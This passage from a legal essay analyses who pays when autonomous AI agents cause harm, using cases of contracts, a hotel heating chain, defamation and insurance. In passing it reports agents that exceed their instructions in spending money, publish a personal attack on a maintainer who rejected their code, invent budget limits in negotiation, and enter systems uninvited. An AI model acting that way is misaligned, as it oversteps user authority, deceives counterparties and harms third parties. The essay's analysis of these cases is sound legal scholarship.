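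Suppose Heyneman had told the agent to spend nothing, and the businessman sued for the full price. A court would ask what the businessman could reasonably understand from the messages, so an instruction he never saw would not count against him. Likewise, the singers in the 1917 Edison case were not bound by a restriction that the record company had kept to itself. If the messages came from Heyneman's own account and read like an ordinary negotiation, Heyneman would probably have to pay. He would have a better chance of avoiding payment if the businessman knew he was dealing with unsupervised software.

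Existing law works less well when Heyneman tries to recover the money. A human assistant who spent $31,000 against instructions would owe him damages, but software cannot owe anything. The developer's terms of service will usually disclaim perfect performance. He could sue the developer in tort, but Herbosch points out that American product liability does not cover purely economic loss, and negligence law sometimes excludes it too. California's AB 316 would stop the developer from using the agent's autonomy as a defense, but it would not give Heyneman a claim.

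The loss therefore tends to stay with the user. That is easy to defend if the developer offered a spending limit that Heyneman ignored, but hard if the product had none.

### Terms that neither company foresaw

A bakery tells its purchasing agent to buy flour as cheaply as possible, and a mill tells its sales agent to secure steady orders. Overnight the two programs agree on a price 8% below the market rate. In exchange, the bakery must pay for 40 tonnes a month for three years, whether or not it takes the flour. Neither company had considered such a clause. Six months later the bakery loses its largest customer and needs only 15 tonnes.

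Under UETA, the American model statute on electronic contracts, the programs could form a contract although nobody reviewed its terms. The bakery would probably have to pay for the 25 tonnes it does not need. Minimum-purchase clauses are common in supply contracts, so a human reader at the mill would have seen nothing odd. A plea of mistake and an appeal to UNCITRAL's rule on unexpected output would probably both fail, because the mill had no reason to suspect that the clause would surprise the bakery. The bakery could more easily escape a promise to give the mill 3% of its revenue.

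The agents might also have made false statements. In Gervais and Nay's experiment, negotiating agents invented budget limits that nobody had given them. If the mill's agent falsely stated that another buyer wanted the flour, the bakery could probably cancel the contract. Courts can set aside a contract because of an important false statement even if the person who made it did not know it was false, so the bakery would not have to prove that anyone at the mill knew.

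A contract is harder to interpret when programs negotiated it. Suppose two companies' programs agree on "40 tonnes, seasonally adjusted", and the companies later disagree about the adjustment. A court would normally ask what the words meant to reasonable people who knew what both parties knew, but here only the programs discussed the adjustment. Desai and Riedl note that agents dealing between businesses have mostly followed agreed protocols that allow specific actions, such as trading shares. Two language models can agree on almost any sentence, without the fixed meanings that a protocol gives each message in advance.

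The court could still read the final document as a flour merchant would. If it found no sensible reading, it could hold the clause too uncertain to enforce. The court can therefore decide this case under existing contract law, even if the result surprises both companies.

### A chain in which nobody was careless

A hotel uses agents from three developers. The first assigns rooms, the second uses key cards and motion sensors to detect which rooms are empty, and the third turns down the heating in empty rooms. One January night a pipe leaks, and the first agent moves an elderly guest to another room. A porter lets him in with a master key. The guest takes a sleeping pill and barely moves, so the second agent lists the room as empty. The third lets the room cool to 8°C, and the guest is hospitalized with hypothermia. Each developer had tested its product well, and the hotel had followed all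 three manuals.

The guest's best argument is that a careful hotel would have tested the agents together. If the court decides this was too much to expect, he will probably lose, because nobody was careless and no single product was defective. The EU's new directive could make a defect easier to prove, but liability under it still requires a defect.

American law also has a rule, section 876 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, for people who cause harm through a common design or substantially assist someone else's wrong. Yao relies on this rule. But the three developers had no common design, and they could not be liable for assisting a wrong because nobody had committed one.

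The danger came from the combination, which no developer sold but the hotel chose. In a longer chain, one agent may engage another during a task, so that no human has chosen the combination.

### An operator who is missing or penniless

In February 2026, as Yao describes, a software maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, respond to comments and write a blog, and had not reviewed the post. The operator came forward, but suppose they had not, and the post had falsely accused the maintainer of taking bribes.

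The maintainer's claim would be against whoever started the agent. Letting an agent publish unchecked accusations is good evidence of carelessness. An American court could let him sue an unnamed defendant and could order the hosting company to disclose the account details. If those details led only to a false name and a stolen card, he would recover nothing from the operator.

An operator who is found may still be unable to pay damages. A student whose agent destroys a hospital's database will not be able to pay $2 million, even if the student is clearly liable.

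Yao suggests that the developer may also be liable if the system could publish damaging claims without a review step. This is plausible when a company runs the agent as a service. The argument is weaker for software that people run on their own machines, because the operator may have removed the review step.

People harmed by hit-and-run drivers or bankrupt builders already have trouble getting compensation, because the person responsible may be impossible to find or unable to pay. Autonomous agents can make this problem worse, since an agent can keep working when its operator is absent, and an operator with little money can do far more damage with an agent than without one.

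### What better records would settle

Yao wants courts to rely mainly on the interaction log, a timestamped record of the user's instructions, the agent's outputs and its use of other software. Heyneman's log would show whether he had forbidden spending and whether the agent had asked before committing him. The hotel's logs would show what information each agent had when it acted, which the guest could hardly reconstruct alone.

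Logs do not help much if nobody knows whose agent acted. Agency law encourages human agents to identify their principals by making an agent who conceals the principal personally liable on the contract, so that the other party can rely on at least one person it knows. Desai and Riedl point out that liability does not deter software. They think a technical requirement could work better, since a seller's system could reject any order that does not identify the principal and the extent of the agent's authority.

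Better evidence would therefore help with the hidden operator and with any dispute about what Heyneman said. It would do little for the bakery or the hotel guest, because even a perfect record would only confirm that nobody had foreseen the clause and nobody had been careless about the heating. The bakery's case does not need a new rule, because both companies chose to bargain through software and could have limited what it might agree to. The guest made no such choice, and compensating him would require a change in the law. The law would also have to change to pay the victims of an operator with no money, or to let users recover purely financial losses from developers whose contracts exclude liability for such losses.

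Even where logs would help, the likely defendant usually controls them. Yao would let courts assume that missing records were unfavourable to the party that should have kept them, or require that party to disprove fault. Herbosch would treat record-keeping as part of reasonable care, and notes that the EU's AI Act already includes logging requirements. These measures should work against established companies, but not against an operator nobody can identify.

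### Treating the user like an employer

Some scholars would make the user of an agent liable for its wrongs, as an employer is for an employee's. Even if courts overlook the fact that software cannot commit a wrong, they might compare a more autonomous agent to an independent contractor, and those who hire contractors are generally not liable for the contractors' wrongs.

Employers are liable for employees because they control how the work gets done. Yao explains that someone who specifies only the result is usually dealing with an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence. Heyneman specified only a result. If courts applied the comparison with employment, users would be less likely to be held liable as their agents became more independent.

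Supporters of the comparison with employment can reply that the reason for excusing a contractor's client does not apply to software. The victim can sue a contractor, who often has insurance, but a software agent has neither legal personality nor money. The reply is convincing, but accepting it means giving up most of the comparison. It supports a rule that users pay when their software does something that would be wrongful if a person did it, and a legislature could adopt that rule directly.

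Such a rule would help the maintainer if he found an operator who could pay. It would not help the hotel guest, because a human employee who turned down the heating in a room recorded as empty would not have been careless. Heyneman's agreement with the businessman would still depend on contract law.

### Strict liability

Strict liability does not require carelessness, so the guest could recover damages under it. A statute might make all three developers liable for the whole injury and let them divide the cost. Yao reports David Vladeck's argument that advanced AI undermines the assumptions of agency law so thoroughly that strict liability may be the only stable way to allocate losses.

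Herbosch sets out the economic argument, which concerns incentives. A developer that is never liable has no financial reason to prevent harm to strangers. Under negligence, it pays nothing once it has taken the required care, so it has little reason to limit how widely people use its product. Under strict liability, it pays for the remaining harm too. If a $40 sensor in each room would prevent an average of $60 in injuries, the developer then has a reason to add it, even if a court would not have required it.

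A liability rule for general-purpose agents needs some limit, because agents cause many losses that the law rightly leaves uncompensated. If the mill's agent offers a better price than a rival mill, the rival loses a customer. Negligence and product liability avoid the problem by requiring carelessness or a defect. A rule without either requirement would need another way to separate wrongful losses from the ordinary effects of competition and advice.

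The obvious answer is to limit strict liability to death, injury and damage to property. The law already protects people against those harms more strongly than against lost business. The guest would recover damages, but Heyneman would not, and neither would the maintainer, whose reputation was harmed.

### Herbosch's combination of rules

Herbosch would make developers strictly liable, with exceptions, and keep the negligence standard for deployers, the people and companies that use an agent. A bystander could claim against both. A deployer who understood the agent's limits and chose to rely on it would have to be more careful, and could recover less from the developer. A doctor using a well-documented tool for reading scans would therefore bear more responsibility than the owner of a driverless car, because the car's possible failures are too varied to explain in a manual.

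His other exception concerns benefits that the developer cannot charge for. A safer car protects cyclists who never paid for it. If the maker had to pay for every remaining accident but received nothing for those the car prevented, it might invest too little. Reducing the maker's liability would leave the cost with injured cyclists, who could have done nothing to avoid it. Herbosch therefore prefers to spread part of the cost through compulsory insurance or public subsidy. That seems right, particularly because a judge in an injury claim would struggle to estimate how many accidents the car prevented.

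Heyneman would do better under this scheme than under current law, because Herbosch criticizes product liability for excluding economic loss. How much he recovered would depend on what the developer had told him about the agent's tendency to exceed instructions.

The hotel case is more awkward because Herbosch's principles give no clear way to divide the damages among the developers. For simplicity, he treats everyone who supplies the technology as a single developer, and says the same principles would determine their shares if they were separate. Those principles favour putting responsibility on whoever best understood the risk, which in this case was the hotel, the only party that knew all three agents were in the building. But he would hold the hotel liable only for negligence, and it was not negligent, so the developers would have to pay.

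Herbosch's treatment of foreseeability is also vulnerable. He argues that deployers can foresee the kind of harm an agent might do because current systems perform specific tasks. For example, a scan reader might misread a scan, and a car might hit something. This described many products reasonably well in 2025, but it does not fit an agent that can negotiate, write code and publish a blog in one afternoon. He concedes that greater autonomy could eventually make the kind of harm unpredictable.

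The concession weakens his scheme less than it might seem to. A developer would be strictly liable even for harm it did not foresee. A deployer can still foresee that a general-purpose agent with access to a bank account may misspend money, even without guessing how, and can restrict that access. The case for such restrictions grows stronger as an agent's abilities widen.

### Shared plans and the interaction log

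Yao borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains intentional action through plans. On Bratman's account, two people share the activity of moving a piano when they meet five conditions: each intends that they move it together, each one's plan depends on the other's part, they adjust to each other's movements, each keeps going while the other does, and both know all this about each other. Yao does not claim that software can share an activity in this sense. But agents behave enough like partners that users supervise them less, and the five conditions help locate where the apparent partnership broke down.

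A court would use the log to examine the step that caused the harm. It would ask whether a human had set a goal, whether the agent's recorded subgoals connected that goal to the step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent had crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation. If the agent took an unauthorised step towards the user's goal, the user would resemble the client of an independent contractor. If the agent had adopted a goal of its own, Yao would compare it to an employee on a frolic and place liability on the developer.

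Some harm arises because a human follows the software's advice. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented and went on defending it after others questioned the citations. Yao would hold professionals responsible for checking such output, unless the product presented invented material as retrieved sources and hid the uncertainty.

In the Davos case, the sponsorship was a step towards Heyneman's goal, so Yao would not hold him responsible unless he had controlled or knowingly approved it. Yao would instead hold the developer responsible if it had built in neither a spending cap nor a request for confirmation. However, the contractor test concerns liability for torts. A lawyer can be an independent contractor and still bind a client to a settlement. If the businessman reasonably believed that Heyneman had agreed, the test does not release Heyneman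 from the contract.

Yao could answer that the framework is about who should bear the loss in the end. Heyneman might have to pay the businessman and then recover the money from the developer. This division is sensible, but it requires a claim for economic loss that American tort law often refuses.

Yao also describes the developer's liability for a drifting agent as strict, although the claim would be for a design defect. Such claims usually depend on whether a reasonable alternative design existed, and Yao's proposal partly supplies one. The developer could have made the agent describe any irreversible or legally important act and wait for approval before carrying it out. A claimant could point to the lack of that step without explaining what happened inside the model.

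The same step would probably have prevented the bakery's problem, because someone would have seen the three-year commitment before it took effect. It would be less useful in the hotel, where every action was a routine step within the agents' permissions. Staff who had to approve each temperature change would soon do so without looking. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to confirmation requests, and Herbosch describes the same effect in doctors who see too many warnings.

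### Building the limits into software

Desai and Riedl start from the fact that an agent built on a language model can only produce text until someone connects it to other programs through an application programming interface (API), which specifies what information one program must send and what it will get back. The model receives instructions, which the user never sees, listing the available connections and how to use them. Unlike a human assistant, who can ignore an order, the model cannot use a connection it lacks.

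Desai and Riedl describe a user, Marla, who asks an agent for the best record player under $500. The agent searches several shops, recommends one at $399 and asks whether to proceed. When she agrees, it sends her card details to the shop, whose system asks her bank for payment. The bank can alert Marla to any payment above $250, and she can dispute the charge afterwards. These safeguards do not depend on the agent fearing a lawsuit. Desai and Riedl would also use agency law's duty of loyalty as a guide for training agents to put their users' interests first. They would design agents to explain their actions so that users can correct them.

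These controls would stop many unwanted purchases, but they would not have stopped the Davos agreement. The agent made that commitment in a negotiation before any money moved, and a bank's limit can block a payment without preventing the debt. Perplexity's assistant used Amazon's ordinary website after Amazon had refused, although Desai and Riedl also argue that an agent cannot buy from a shop without the shop's cooperation. In the July 2026 incidents, agents entered systems whose owners had not invited them.

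Desai and Riedl's approach can answer part of this objection. The agent also needs a connection to send messages, so a developer could hold any message that appears to promise money until the user approves it. A supplier could also refuse to treat a message as binding without an electronic statement of the agent's authority. But recognising a promise in ordinary prose takes judgment, and businesspeople often commit themselves without using the word "agree". Software controls are most reliable for standardised actions such as card payments.

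Controls on autonomous agents complement liability rules but cannot replace them, because courts still need rules for who should pay when a control fails. A court could treat a cheap and widely available control as evidence of what a careful developer would have provided.

### A legal person with its own money

The remaining proposal is to make the agent a legal person for limited purposes and give it assets or insurance from which victims could claim. Herbosch writes that a legislature would have to decide what the agent could legally do, how it would acquire property, and which human would represent it. He doubts that legal personhood is worth the trouble while agents still need human representatives.

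Legal personhood for the agent would help Heyneman in the Davos case. If the agent had made the contract in its own name, the businessman could have claimed only against its fund, much as some creditors in Roman law could claim only up to the value of a slave's fund. But the promise he received would then have been backed by perhaps $500. The hotel guest would gain little, because the agent would still have to commit a wrong before it owed damages, unless liability were strict.

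Desai and Riedl object that personhood could shield companies from liability. A company could assign its riskiest work to an agent with almost no money and keep the profits elsewhere. Supporters can reply that the law could require a minimum fund or insurance and make the owner pay whatever it did not cover.

With those safeguards, however, the insurance protects victims and the personhood adds very little. The law can require a car's owner to insure it without making the car a legal person. A legislature could similarly require anyone who runs certain kinds of agent to have insurance, and the student's victim would then have somebody to claim from. According to Yao, insurers have already begun to sell cover for AI liability, including a product for small businesses launched in March 2026. Yao warns that insurance can encourage carelessness unless liability depends on safeguards such as confirmation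 requests, and suggests that insurers could also charge less for systems with them.

Compulsory insurance would still miss the hidden operator, who is unlikely to buy a policy or register an agent. Motor insurance has the same gap, and in Britain the insurers fund a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar fund for AI agents could pay the maintainer even if no one found the operator. But careful users and developers would pay for harm done by strangers, and the fund would need a way to confirm that an agent wrote the post rather than an anonymous person.
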